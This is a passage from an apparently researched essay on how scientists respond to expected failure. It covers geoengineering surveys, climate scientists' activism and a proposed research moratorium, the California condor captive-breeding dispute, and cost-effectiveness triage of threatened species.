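Solar geoengineering looks like an even clearer case of a response to failure. The best-known proposal is to spray tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This could work within years and cost relatively little, but it would not keep the oceans from becoming more acidic, and ending it suddenly would put ecosystems under great stress.

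In 2006 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen proposed geoengineering as an unwelcome but increasingly necessary response to governments' failure to cut emissions. According to *Crafting a public for geoengineering*, scientists then began discussing such ideas openly, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, set up a working group on them. Crutzen's pessimism about emissions cuts thus helped bring attention to a marginal subject.

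Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019) surveyed 723 climate negotiators and IPCC scientists for *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change*. Respondents who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering. One might expect pessimism to increase support, and Astrid Dannenberg said in *The future of geoengineering*, her own account of the study, that the result had surprised both researchers.

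The researchers found what they had expected only for damage in respondents' own countries. In one version of the analysis, people who expected very bad effects at home were about 18 percentage points more likely than others to want more spending on geoengineering research, while those who expected very bad effects for the world were about 17 points less likely. Someone who expected both would be about as supportive as someone who expected neither. Each step up a four-point scale of confidence in governments' pledges was associated with 13 points more support.

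The scientists were also much less enthusiastic than the negotiators.

| Share in favour, among those with an opinion | Negotiators | IPCC scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Including geoengineering in climate negotiations | 50% | 31% |
| More investment in research and development | 64% | 31% |
| Large-scale use in a climate emergency | 68% | 52% |

Distrust of governments may explain why pessimists were opposed. A scientist who expects governments to break their promises on emissions has little reason to trust them to control the global temperature. Some people may also be more worried about all large risks, including those of an untested technology. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

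This finding is compatible with the New Scientist poll, in which about a third of IPCC contributors said that poor progress on emissions had made them more favourable to geoengineering research. The finding compares different people, whereas the poll concerns changes in the same person's views. Suppose support runs from 0 to 10, and an optimist starts at 5 and a pessimist at 2. If ten years of poor progress raised both by one point, the pessimist would still be less supportive.

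Researchers in this area also do not seem to treat geoengineering as a replacement for cutting emissions, the role Gore once feared adaptation would take. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour?*, asked experts to divide a budget among climate policies. Experts on geoengineering gave as much priority to mitigation as other climate experts did, and gave little to reflecting sunlight. Because the budget was hypothetical, the survey does not show what happens to mitigation research when real money is short.

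Experts may also want a remedy studied without wanting it used. *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, a more recent survey of experts in India and the United States, found that most wanted more research, but only 3% supported using solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it. Support for removing carbon dioxide from the air was much higher, at 44%. Callaghan and colleagues list carbon dioxide removal, like adaptation, among the fastest-growing subjects.

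### Describing decline and testing remedies

Conservation researchers often choose between recording a loss and studying how to stop it. Williams and colleagues classified 959 articles published in 20 conservation journals over about two decades up to 2017. Of these, 43% only described the state of nature, without linking changes to any cause, and 70% did not propose a response.

They contrasted this with research on three groups of birds that conservationists have helped. In South Asia, early papers recorded the collapse of vulture populations. Researchers took several years to find the cause, which was diclofenac, a painkiller that vets gave to cattle. It poisoned vultures that fed on the carcasses. Researchers then identified a safe alternative drug and tested captive breeding and diclofenac-free zones. The decline has slowed, and some populations have begun to recover. Whooping cranes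 increased from only 15 in 1938 to 483 in the wild by the winter of 2016–17 after similarly intensive work.

The culture of hopelessness that Swaisgood and Sheppard write about could be one reason a large share of papers only describe decline. Someone who thinks nothing will save a species may still want to document it. Evans (2020) makes the same connection in the title *Effective conservation science must shift away from doomsday views and toward solutions*.

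Williams and colleagues give more practical explanations. Most conservation researchers trained in ecology, which equips them to count animals but not to change farming or fishing. Designing a workable remedy may also require economists and political scientists, and such mixed teams find it harder to win grants. Local projects may be hard to generalise from, so researchers may expect studies of them to attract few citations. But papers on remedies did not clearly receive fewer citations than others when Williams and colleagues checked.

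The share of papers that proposed no response fell from 83% to 67% over the period, even as governments missed their targets. This is another reason to doubt that hopelessness is the main cause, because hopelessness should have made such papers more common. The share that tested a remedy rose from 9% to 17%, though Williams and colleagues could not rule out that this increase was due to chance. Because the literature was also growing, the number of such tests must have risen faster than their share.

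The sample may also undercount remedies. It leaves out reports that are not peer-reviewed, and government agencies often set up teams to solve a particular problem without caring whether anyone publishes the result. A warden who stops poaching but never writes about it does not appear in the sample. Conservationists also keep discovering new threats, so papers that describe them will always be needed.

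### Who sets the agenda

Governments and funders seem to influence the choice of subject more than researchers' forecasts do. IPCC authors wrote at length about 1.5 °C because governments had asked them to. Williams and colleagues ask funders and journals to support work on remedies, and suggest that universities count time spent with conservation organisations towards promotion. *New map grapples with rapid growth of climate change literature*, from the University of Leeds, also notes that more research on solutions would require a change in funding.

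Expected failure is still relevant, since officials and funders form expectations too. Adaptation became a large subject after governments, as well as scientists, accepted that some warming was inevitable. Pessimism among funders may therefore redirect a field more than pessimism among researchers. A scientist who expects 3 °C of warming can do little research on it if the only grants on offer are for studying 1.5 °C.

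Wynes and colleagues could test whether researchers' own expectations or targets and grants determine which warming levels they study by asking IPCC authors, in their next survey, how much warming their latest paper assumed. If researchers follow their own expectations, those who expect 3 °C should study that level more often than those who expect 2 °C. If targets and grants determine the choice, both groups should mostly answer 1.5 or 2 °C. The most informative answers would come from scientists who choose their subjects most freely, such as tenured professors who need little money for their work. If even they study 1.5 °C while expecting 3 °C, funding is probably not the whole explanation, and habit or the wish to be useful to governments may also matter.

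## From research to advocacy, and calls to stop the research

Some scientists conclude that further research will not make governments act, and turn to campaigning or protest. Three climate researchers have gone further and proposed that their colleagues stop much of the research.

### Why more evidence may seem pointless

*The tragedy of climate change science* (Glavovic, Smith and White, 2021) starts from a record that few climate scientists dispute. Governments have agreed for decades that global environmental change is real, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions have grown by 67% since the IPCC's first report in 1990. If governments believe the scientists and still do not cut emissions, something other than ignorance is stopping them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, by contrast, some governments took drastic measures quickly, although scientists could offer only partial answers.

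Suppose a government will act only if it is both convinced of the problem and willing to bear the cost. If the chance that it is convinced is 95% and the chance that it is willing is 10%, the chance that it acts is 9.5%. Research that raises the first figure to 96% raises the chance of action to 9.6%, while a campaign that raises the second to 11% raises it to about 10.5%. An extra percentage point of willingness thus adds nearly ten times as much as an extra point of conviction. But a scientist should campaign only if she can shift willingness, and she may be much better at research than at politics.

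The reasoning also assumes that research can influence governments only by convincing them. Research that makes solar panels cheaper reduces what a government has to give up, which makes it more willing to act. Emissions might also have grown faster without the evidence, so their growth doesn't prove that the evidence had no effect.

### How many scientists campaign or protest

The largest body of evidence is a survey of 9,220 scientists in 115 countries, from all fields and career stages, published as *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024). UC San Diego's *Climate Crisis Survey Reveals Scientists’ Willingness to Act* reports that 83% of respondents were worried about climate change and 91% thought that limiting it would take fundamental social, political and economic change. Most had changed their own habits, with 69% driving less and 51% flying less, but fewer had acted politically.

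| What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 29% |
| Legal protest | 23% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% |

About half said they would be willing to do some of these things in future.

These shares are probably too high for scientists as a whole. Fewer than 4% of the team's 250,000 emails led to a response, and the researchers acknowledge that people already involved in climate issues may have been keener to answer. About 920 respondents had taken part in civil disobedience, which is 0.4% of the emails sent. The true share among the scientists contacted is presumably between 0.4% and 10%.

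Some scientists have still protested publicly. In April 2022, after the IPCC published a new report, more than 1,000 scientists in 25 countries joined demonstrations by a group called Scientist Rebellion, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Stage Worldwide Climate Change Protests After IPCC Report*. In London that month, members of a related group, Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, pasted research papers and glued their hands to the windows of the government's energy department. Police arrested eight or nine of them.

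*Going Beyond Research*, Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues' summary of the survey, explains the gap between worry and action with a two-step model. A scientist must first become willing to act. Low worry, doubt that activism works, a sense of having little in common with activists, or fear of losing credibility or being punished can prevent this. Willing scientists may still do nothing because they lack time or opportunity, or don't know of a group to join. The model implies that inviting willing scientists to a meeting might do much more to get them to act than an inspiring lecture would.

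### Pessimism or confidence in protest

Worry alone does not predict action well. Even if every respondent who had engaged in advocacy was worried, about two-thirds of the worried scientists had not.

Worrying is also different from expecting failure. The closest evidence on pessimism is Nature's survey of IPCC authors. At least a quarter of respondents must have both expected at least 3 °C of warming and engaged in advocacy, given how many did each. Pessimism about warming therefore does not prevent advocacy, but the totals are not enough to tell whether the pessimists were more active than their colleagues.

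How scientists see their profession seems to matter more to their activism than how strongly they identify with it. Samuel Finnerty, a psychologist at Lancaster University, and his colleagues surveyed 329 natural and social scientists in 41 countries for *Scientists’ identities shape engagement with environmental activism*. Those who thought that activism was compatible with objectivity, and that scientists have a duty to look after the environment, were more likely to take part in environmental activism, even when the researchers controlled for how far people saw themselves as activists. Lancaster University's *The ‘nature’ of the scientist identity* reports that respondents who saw more conflict between science and activism were more likely to see technology as the sole solution to the environmental crisis.

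The survey does not show whether scientists protest because they think it compatible with their work or come to think so after protesting. Finnerty's later research suggests that both happen. For two years he took part in the meetings and protests of Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a British network of roughly 400 people. *Scientists as activists* (Finnerty, 2026) describes how members' moral convictions tended to grow stronger as they took part in more protests.

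He also writes that some of them risked arrest because they were frustrated that years of publishing and advising had changed so little, and because they believed they could achieve something by acting together. The expectancy-value model would predict this combination of pessimism about their earlier methods and hope about protest, since a scientist who thinks that neither papers nor protests will work has no more reason to protest than to publish.

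However, Finnerty studied only people who had already joined. Comparing them with equally frustrated scientists who did not join could have shown whether confidence in protest explained who joined. He was also an active member of the group, which gave him access to its planning but may have made him more sympathetic to its members' explanations. The two-step model offers some independent support, because it lists doubt that activism works as one reason scientists are unwilling to take part.

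### The proposal for a moratorium

Glavovic, Smith and White study planning and how societies adapt to environmental change, and Glavovic was a coordinating lead author of the IPCC's 2019 chapter on sea-level rise. They argue that under an unwritten contract, the public pays for science and governments use the results for the public good. They say governments have broken this contract, and that scientists who keep working as though it still held are distracting attention from a political problem.

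Glavovic and colleagues consider three options. Scientists could carry on with better data and better communication, but decades of this have not worked. They could do more social science and advocacy to find out what blocks action and help remove it. Glavovic and colleagues supported such efforts until recently, but they see no evidence that these would change governments quickly enough. The remaining option is to stop the research.

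The scope of the moratorium is less clear than the headline suggests. In the abstract they call for a moratorium on "climate change research", without qualification. In the article itself they want to end research that is "simply documenting global warming and maladaptation" (adaptation that goes wrong), and to halt IPCC assessments after the sixth, which was then almost complete. They repeat the narrower wording in the popular version, University of Waikato's *Scientists call for a moratorium on climate change research*. A later chapter, *A new season for climate change science and praxis?*, targets "climate change science-as-usual". On the narrower reading, work such as developing better batteries could continue.

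The moratorium would last until governments were willing to meet their responsibilities in good faith. Scientists could disagree for years about whether a particular government had done so.

Grist's *Nobody is listening to climate scientists* suggests that the moratorium is better described as a strike. Strikers gain leverage by withholding something the other side wants, but Glavovic and colleagues argue that governments ignore climate research. A government that ignores the IPCC's reports loses little if they stop, and some governments might even be relieved.

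Glavovic and colleagues' best answer is that the moratorium is a form of publicity. Voters who no longer notice new reports might notice if thousands of scientists stopped work. This is possible, but Glavovic and colleagues offer no evidence for it. They reject the second option because there is no evidence that it will bring transformative action in time, and the same is true of the third, the moratorium.

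Other scientists objected on moral grounds. Scientific American reported a mixed reception on Twitter. Some sympathised with the frustration, while others argued that scientists have an ethical duty to continue their research and should seek social change in other ways. This objection is strongest where documenting a change protects people from it. Engineers planning sea walls around Manila Bay, for example, need continued measurements of how fast the water is rising and the land is sinking. Residents would suffer from a moratorium on these measurements, although they had no part in breaking the contract.

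Naomi Oreskes made a more limited proposal. She argued that scientists now understand the physics of climate change well enough for the IPCC's physical science group to stop producing its report. The physicists Hossenfelder and Palmer objected in *Seeking Certainty on Climate Change*, written to the magazine that had published her essay. Her proposal would keep the panel's work on impacts and on cutting emissions, so it does not depend on putting pressure on governments. One can accept it simply because the physics report has served its purpose.

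Glavovic decided not to take part in the IPCC's next assessment. The journalist Raymond Zhong reported that few of Glavovic's colleagues seemed ready to join him, although many had similarly little faith in governments. The number of climate papers published in 2026 suggests that research has not stopped.

### Survival ecology

Two months before the moratorium article appeared, the conservation scientists Gardner and Bullock proposed in *In the Climate Emergency, Conservation Must Become Survival Ecology* (2021) that their field respond to failure by changing its goal rather than stopping work. They argue that climate change will condemn many species whatever conservationists do, so preventing extinctions is largely obsolete as an aim, and that conservationists should instead try to maintain a planet on which people and other species can thrive.

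Part of Gardner and Bullock's argument is about persuasion. The public sees saving other species as noble but optional, and the world spends about $24.3 billion a year on protected areas, roughly the size of the beard-grooming industry. Gardner and Bullock think governments would pay more to protect the conditions for human civilisation. Their position resembles that of the new conservationists, but they would manage the whole system rather than favour the particular species and habitats that supply a service.

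The other part concerns what conservationists do. Because many places will become too hot or dry for the species that live there, survival ecologists would move species on a massive scale to places that will suit them, and perhaps establish whole ecosystems elsewhere. Gardner and Bullock compare the decision to jumping out of a burning building, and acknowledge that introduced species have been a major cause of extinctions and that ecologists often cannot predict the results.

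The argument is weakest in its step from "we cannot save every species" to "saving species is largely obsolete". A conservationist who cannot prevent all extinctions may still prevent some. Gardner and Bullock accept that keeping as much of today's biodiversity as possible is desirable, and they would still manage protected areas. The practical disagreement is therefore about how to divide limited money between protecting an existing forest and preparing for what will replace it.

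That choice depends on forecasts, which may be wrong. Gardner and Bullock ask whether people should re-establish coral reefs elsewhere if the reefs can no longer survive where they are. Vogt-Vincent and colleagues deny that scientists know reefs will collapse worldwide, so they would presumably be slower to give up on the present sites.

Some conservationists worry about appealing to human interests at all, because treating nature as a resource helped cause its decline. Gardner and Bullock reply that arguments for protecting nature for its own sake have been just as unsuccessful.

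Gardner and Bullock also want conservationists to become activists and to consider non-violent civil disobedience. They count the climate protests since 2018 as a success, because many countries declared a climate emergency and the environment became the third-largest concern of British voters in 2019. Glavovic and colleagues disagree, and see protest and advocacy as strategies that governments have not heeded. Gardner and Bullock measure success by public attention, while Glavovic and colleagues measure it by emissions and policy. Attention may come years before policy, so both could have been right about the facts in 2021.

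### What protest costs

One fear is that advocacy makes scientists less credible. Ulf Büntgen argued in 2024 for keeping climate science distinct from climate activism. In reply, *Science is not value free* (2024), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, accuses some critics of attacking advocacy itself to avoid stating the values on which they disagree with the advocate. That is a fair complaint about some critics, but it leaves open whether the public trusts scientists less after seeing them arrested.

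Researchers have tested whether advocacy reduces scientists' credibility. Euronews (2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read about a legal march or an act of civil disobedience against offshore drilling. In some versions a scientist endorsed the protest, in others a scientist took part, and in the control version only ordinary citizens were involved. According to Finnerty, a study with this design found no general loss of credibility, but experiments on disruptive protest have had mixed results. *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the type of advocacy and the political setting. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* reports no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens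 or weakens trust.

Nobody seems to have measured how much research time scientists lose to advocacy, but a rough calculation suggests that the loss is small. If the 29% of scientists who engage in advocacy each took half a day a week from their research, a field would lose about 3% of its working time. Most of them probably spend less, and some campaign at weekends.

Individual scientists can face much harsher consequences for advocacy. On 15 December 2022 two climate scientists, Rose Abramoff and Peter Kalmus, walked on stage at the American Geophysical Union's annual meeting and unfurled a banner urging colleagues to leave the lab for the streets. The disruption lasted less than a minute, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2023). Abramoff recounts in *I'm a scientist who spoke up about climate change* that the union expelled both from the conference, withdrew the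 research they had presented and began a misconduct inquiry.

On 3 January, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee dismissed Rose Abramoff from a job that involved measuring carbon emissions from soil. Sierra Club's *Meet Rose Abramoff, Climate Scientist Turned Climate Activist* (2024) reports that officials found the protest had violated the laboratory's code. WUNC's *For her climate protests (and arrests), a scientist loses her job* (2023) reports that she had also been arrested three times for earlier protests, most recently in November after chaining herself to an airport fence.

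Kalmus still had his job at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later that month, Common Dreams reported. Abramoff lost hers at Oak Ridge over the same protest, so the risk evidently depends partly on the employer. Accounts differ on who told Oak Ridge about the protest. Abramoff said the union had complained to both employers, while a source quoted by the newsletter HEATED implied that the union's official had not contacted Oak Ridge.

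The dismissal led 2,385 Earth scientists to sign a letter criticising the union, according to Carleton University's *Climate Commons Stands in Solidarity with Dr. Rose Abramoff*, and a year later Abramoff and Kalmus sat on a panel at the same conference. But colleagues who fear punishment will probably remember the dismissal better than the panel. Cases like hers make the news, but a university may never have to explain why it quietly declined to renew an activist's contract.

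### Added to research, or instead of it

Most scientists who campaign seem to do so alongside their research. One of those arrested in London told Finnerty, "We've tried everything else. We are trying everything else still", then listed research, papers and meetings with policymakers. Gardner and Bullock propose civil disobedience in addition to conservation science. Scientific American reported that most activist scientists were not calling for a moratorium.

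Finnerty and his colleagues also interviewed 27 scientists in 11 countries. *Between Two Worlds*, their account of the interviews, describes some who regarded their own research and teaching as a form of advocacy. One of them, a doctoral student in psychology, had chosen to study environmental issues for this reason.

This evidence would miss many people who made the opposite choice, because of survivorship bias. Glavovic gave up working on the IPCC's assessments as a matter of principle, but he did not give up research altogether. Abramoff's employer dismissed her from her research post. Both cases are well documented because Glavovic and Abramoff wrote about them, while an ecologist who resigns to run a campaign office may have no reason to write about it.

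## When a species is thought beyond saving

Conservationists who are hopeful about their field can still lose hope for one species. They then have to decide whether to keep spending money on it, and if they stop too early, they may never learn that it could have been saved. American ornithologists argued over this decision for the California condor, a large vulture, in the early 1980s.

### The condor dispute

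By 1982, when 22 condors were left, naturalists had been predicting the bird's extinction for ninety years. As the historian Peter Alagona (2004) recounts in *Biography of a "Feathered Pig"*, an 1890 article called it "A Doomed Bird", and in 1906 another naturalist predicted it would last a few years at most. The ornithologist Joseph Grinnell disagreed in 1937, arguing that the species would disappear only if people went on doing nothing for it.

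In 1980 the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity, started a programme of intensive research and captive breeding for the California condor. A condor normally lays a single egg but often lays a second if she loses the first, so biologists planned to take the first eggs and raise the chicks themselves. Nobody had bred the species in captivity, according to Stanford University's *Conservation of the California Condor*, and an attempt in the 1950s had failed.

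The programme divided the condor's advocates. Audubon's national office supported it, but its largest local chapter fought it. In 1981 the Point Reyes Bird Observatory in California devoted a whole newsletter to the debate. Burr Heneman, the observatory's former director, looks back on the debate in *The condor recovery debate, 30 years later*.

Some opponents thought the rescue could not work. Field biologists who knew the condors well considered them too fragile for the experiment. Dave DeSante argued in the newsletter that even if condors bred in captivity, a species that breeds only every other year would produce too few young to make a difference.

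In *The Condor Case* (1981), the Berkeley zoologist Frank Pitelka complained that Audubon and the federal government had set aside $1.25 million for a bird that was "almost certainly doomed". He wanted someone to compare the condor with other uses of the money, and he listed several. Birds such as the yellow-billed cuckoo were declining in California's riverside woodlands. Mono Lake, where thousands of grebes and phalaropes stop on migration, was shrinking and becoming saltier. Only about 30% of the prime coastal wetland of 1900 was left. Pitelka granted that the condor was a powerful symbol and that biologists would learn things from it that could help other species, but he feared that a costly failure would damage the rest of conservation.

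Others cared most about wildness. Carl Koford, who had studied condors since the 1930s, wanted to keep them "forever free". David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, compared condors in zoos to "feathered pigs" and said that a condor was only 5% bones, blood and feathers, and the rest was habitat. His son Kenneth, a nature writer, thought that if condors were going to die out, they should do so without radio transmitters. In the newsletter, the birder Rich Stallcup told the condors to stay as long as they could and then "die with the dignity that has always been yours". He wanted people to protect the birds' remaining range and otherwise leave them alone. Yudkowsky used a similar phrase in 2022, but to urge people to keep working against the odds.

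These objections depended to different degrees on the risk that captive breeding would fail. If it had been certain to succeed, DeSante would have had no reason to object. Pitelka could still have preferred the wetlands, though he would have lost part of his argument. Koford, Stallcup and the Browers would have objected just as strongly, because a condor in a cage was not what they wanted to save.

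Some activists also worried that land would lose its protection if the condors were moved to a zoo, because developers had to leave it alone only while wild condors used it.

### What happened to the condors

Brower and Koford had assumed that condors mainly needed more undisturbed land. By the 1970s other researchers noticed that the birds were leaving plenty of food and good nesting sites unused. Poison caused four of the 16 deaths that biologists recorded between 1982 and 1986, and no wilderness reserve could protect the birds from it because they travelled so far to feed.

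In the winter of 1984–85 six adult condors died, 40% of the wild flock, leaving only one breeding pair. Federal officials decided to capture every bird. The National Audubon Society, which had supported captive breeding from early on, sued to keep a few in the wild to guide condors released later. On Easter Sunday 1987 a team netted the last wild condor, a seven-year-old male called AC-9.

The quarrel then ended quickly. With every condor in captivity, both sides wanted to return them to the wild, and within weeks Brower was writing about how to release them. By 1992 there were 52 condors, and biologists released the first birds that year.

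Pitelka exclaimed "What lunacy!" at a condor recovery plan that would not yield its results until 2015. At the end of that year there were 435 condors, 268 of them in the wild. By the end of 2025 there were 607, with 392 in the wild, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026). The local news site BenitoLink (2026) later reported a total of 596, after deaths and failed nests in central California.

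The forecast that captive breeding would fail was wrong, but it may still have been reasonable, since rescues given a 10% chance should succeed about one time in ten. But DeSante's calculations about slow breeding mattered less than the keepers' ability to obtain extra eggs.

The wild flock still cannot sustain itself. From 2023 to 2025, an average of about 17 wild chicks left the nest each year and about 34 free-flying birds died, not counting 21 that bird flu killed in 2023. Without the roughly 43 birds a year that zoos supplied for release, the flock would have shrunk by about 17 a year.

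Lead is the main reason. Condors swallow bullet fragments when they eat animals that hunters have shot. Lead has killed at least 161 free-flying condors since 1992, half of those whose cause of death is known, and it killed nine in 2025. The care this requires is expensive, and by 2007 the programme's partners were spending more than $5 million a year.

Stallcup's objection has held up better than DeSante's. Heneman wonders whether the programme has saved the condor or created "a very large, free-range condor zoo". Every bird wears a numbered tag and transmitters. Staff put out clean carcasses to keep the birds away from lead, and aim to catch each one twice a year for blood tests. Today's condors would have horrified Koford, but they are closer to what he wanted than the condors of 1987 were, and people who value wildness can reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

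The condors are also becoming wilder, which has put them in more danger. According to UC Santa Cruz's *An adventurous vulture's plight*, visits to the feeding stations fell by 52% in the central Californian flock and by 85% in the southern one over 27 years. The birds now search more widely for food, and fewer than ten meals of contaminated meat a year are enough to determine whether a flock can sustain itself.

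### A formula for triage

Pitelka had asked for a comparison between the condor and its alternatives, and conservationists now have a formula for making one. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009) complained in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species* that the usual rankings of species left out what a project would cost and how likely it was to work. They proposed ranking projects by efficiency:

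efficiency = W × B × S / C

- W is the weight, or how much people value the species compared with others, for example because it has no close relatives. If all species count equally, W is 1 for each.
- B is the benefit, the amount by which a successful project would raise the species' chance of surviving.
- S is the probability that the project succeeds.
- C is the cost.

In a hypothetical example, two projects are for different species, each with a weight of 1. The first project would raise its species' chance of survival by 0.8 and costs 10 units of money. The second would raise its species' chance by 0.3, costs 9 units and has a 90% chance of success, so its efficiency is 1 × 0.3 × 0.9 / 9 = 0.03. The first project's efficiency depends on how likely people think it is to succeed.

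| Believed S for the first project | Efficiency of the first | Efficiency of the second | Project with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.030 | First |
| 0.375 | 0.030 | 0.030 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.030 | Second |

Two biologists who agree about everything except S will fund different species if one puts it at 0.5 and the other at 0.2.

The formula can count closeness to extinction heavily in a species' favour, as the New South Wales government found when it used a version without weights. *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes how the state ranked projects for 368 species. Experts started by assuming that, without help, a critically endangered species had a 5% chance of having a viable population in 100 years and a vulnerable one had a 90% chance. Most projects aimed to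 raise the chance to 95%, so the benefit was about 0.9 for a critically endangered species and 0.05 for a vulnerable one. A species lost priority if people thought its project would fail or if the project was expensive.

The state's method for estimating S makes it sensitive to small differences in experts' optimism. For every action in a project, such as poisoning foxes at one site, experts estimated three probabilities: that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would then recover there. The state multiplied them all, so a project with three actions has nine probabilities. If one expert puts each at 0.9, S is 0.39, and if another puts each at 0.8, S is 0.13. In the example above, that difference is enough to decide which species gets the money. Since forecasts partly reflect an expert's temperament, some of the difference may have little to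 do with the project's prospects.

The method also gives more thorough plans a lower S. A fourth action with the same probabilities of 0.9 would lower S from 0.39 to 0.28, even if managers had added it as a precaution.

Cost affected the ranking more than pessimistic estimates did. The cheapest project in New South Wales cost about A$17,000 over 50 years and the most expensive about A$23.5 million. Cheaper projects ranked higher, while Brazill-Boast and colleagues found no significant relationship between rank and either benefit or S. A pessimistic estimate is most likely to decide which of two projects ranks higher when they cost about the same.

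The condor would have ranked low even if success had been certain. The first 100 projects on the state's list would together cost about A$483,000 a year, an average of less than A$5,000 each. A plant project that costs $5,000 a year, with B and S both at 0.5, has an efficiency of 0.25 / 5,000, or 0.00005. A condor programme that costs $5 million a year, with a B of 0.9 and certain success, has an efficiency of 0.9 / 5,000,000, or 0.00000018. The plant project's efficiency is nearly 280 times higher. People would have to value the condor as much as about 280 plant species to fund it first, and some evidently do. Pitelka's question about money therefore did not depend on his belief that the bird was doomed.

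### Estimates that nobody corrects

An agency that funds a project can find out whether its estimate of S was right. Staff monitor the species, and the New South Wales database lets them revise their estimates as results come in. If the agency refuses to fund a project because S looks too low, there are no results, and the low estimate stays on file.

The agency therefore corrects overestimates more often than underestimates. Suppose there are 100 similar projects, each with a true S of 0.5. By chance, experts estimate S at 0.7 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half, and the agency funds only those with estimates above 0.375. After some years it learns that the 50 funded projects succeed about half the time, and lowers its estimate for them to 0.5. It learns nothing about the other 50, so their estimates stay at 0.3. The average estimate has fallen from 0.5, which was correct, to 0.4.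 The agency has become too pessimistic even though its staff monitored honestly and revised every estimate they had results for.

For example, after the failure in the 1950s, a cautious official could have given captive breeding of condors a very low S. If the agencies had then followed Stallcup's advice, nobody would ever have had grounds to raise it. The last condors would have died in the wild, which would have seemed to confirm the low S.

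Monitoring can also make a successful project look like a failure. Lead exposure among condors has risen despite California's bans on lead ammunition, and the number of birds with potentially lethal levels in their blood almost doubled in five years. But when researchers accounted for the condors' wider travels and the growing number of wild pigs that hunters shoot, they found that the bans and public education had reduced exposure. Victoria Bakker, the study's lead author, warned in a UC Santa Cruz article that people could abandon successful policies because worsening conditions hide their effect.

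New South Wales does not automatically stop funding a project when its rank falls, because Brazill-Boast and colleagues think the greater risk is giving a project too little time to show results. The state also does not rank species it knows very little about, so that a lack of knowledge is not treated as a low chance of success. Agencies could go further and set aside a small share of the budget, perhaps 5%, for projects whose S is low but very uncertain. Most of these projects would fail, but each would provide evidence about a chance of success that had only been guessed.

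### The Romeo error

The most pessimistic estimate is that a species is already extinct. S is then zero, and so is the project's efficiency, whatever the other numbers are. Collar (1998), in *Extinction by assumption*, uses the term "Romeo error" for giving up on a living species in the belief that it is extinct, after Romeo, who killed himself because he wrongly thought Juliet was dead.

His example is the Philippine island of Cebu, which had ten kinds of bird found nowhere else. The Philippine zoologist Dioscoro Rabor searched the island from 1947, partly from the air. He found no original forest and only one of the ten birds. In 1959 he published a paper that referred to the other nine in the past tense, although he allowed that some might survive in places he had missed. An international bird conservation council reprinted the paper, reference books listed the nine as extinct, and ornithologists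 largely stopped looking. The council's president was Dillon Ripley, who in 1981 urged officials to "take the ultimate risk" for the condor.

Newspapers had published evidence that Rabor was wrong. In March 1957 President Ramon Magsaysay of the Philippines died when his plane hit a ridge on Cebu, and reporters wrote that thick jungle was hampering the rescuers. That jungle was beside a three-square-kilometre patch of forest that a visiting biologist, Rob Timmins, spotted in 1992. There he saw the Cebu flowerpecker, a small songbird that nobody had recorded since 1906. Observers have since found four of the nine missing birds. Collar thinks the forest may easily have been large enough for all ten in the late 1950s.

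By 2005 scientists estimated that 85 to 105 Cebu flowerpeckers were left and that the number was falling. In NRDC's *What the Eight Latest Bird Extinctions Can Tell Us*, the ornithologist Stuart Butchart says that conservationists could have saved much more of the habitat if they had not given up. Search for Lost Birds' *Cebu Flowerpecker* dates the latest documented record to 1997.

The harm done by the mistake is less certain than Butchart suggests. The forest was inside a national park that the government had created in 1936 but never paid a guard to protect, so officials were neglecting it before anyone declared the birds extinct. Rediscovery did not bring quick protection either. By 1997, after five years of local campaigning, four families had settled inside the forest and about twenty more on its edge. Still, the mistake left people without a reason to press the government to protect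 the birds, during perhaps thirty years when there was more forest to save.

Rabor was not careless by the standards of his time. In *Rediscovery of the Cebu Flowerpecker Dicaeum quadricolor*, Dutson, Magsalay and Timmins wrote that he had "very reasonably surmised" that deforestation had wiped the birds out. His guess came to be treated as fact as one author after another copied it. Collar suggests that more than one authority should have to approve a listing as extinct, and that a category such as "apparently extinct" would keep people searching. But searching costs money, and some of it would be spent looking for species that really are gone.

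### Rescues that failed

Collar quotes Soulé's 1987 line that "there are no hopeless cases, only people without hope and expensive cases". This describes the condor well, but other species have died out despite conservationists' efforts.

*Partula turgida* was a land snail from the South Pacific. People brought a predatory snail to the islands to control another introduced species, but it ate the native snails instead. Conservationists took the survivors into captivity, where a parasite infected the colony and destroyed the snails' digestive glands. Daszak and Cunningham (1998), in *Wildlife disease biology comes of age*, call this the first definitive account of an infection causing a species' extinction. Captive breeding probably gave the species some extra years, but it also put every remaining snail where one disease could kill them all.

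The Catarina pupfish, a small freshwater fish from Mexico, survived in captivity for about 20 years after it disappeared from the wild. It did not breed successfully, and the last few died in 2014, as Roberts and Fisher (2020) record in a correction to *Schrödinger's cat extinction paradox*.

These two species may have been beyond saving with the methods available at the time. But in 1980 it would have been hard to distinguish the condor's prospects from theirs. The condor also had a tiny population and a failed breeding attempt, and people who opposed capturing it had sensible worries about captivity. Keepers learned which species would breed in captivity by trying to breed them.

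The effort took money and time, although a tank of fish is presumably much cheaper to keep than a flock of condors. In 1998 another 15 species of *Partula* survived only in captivity. Keepers who spent time on a colony they could not save had less time for those they could, which is Pitelka's argument on a smaller scale.

### Arguments for and against triage

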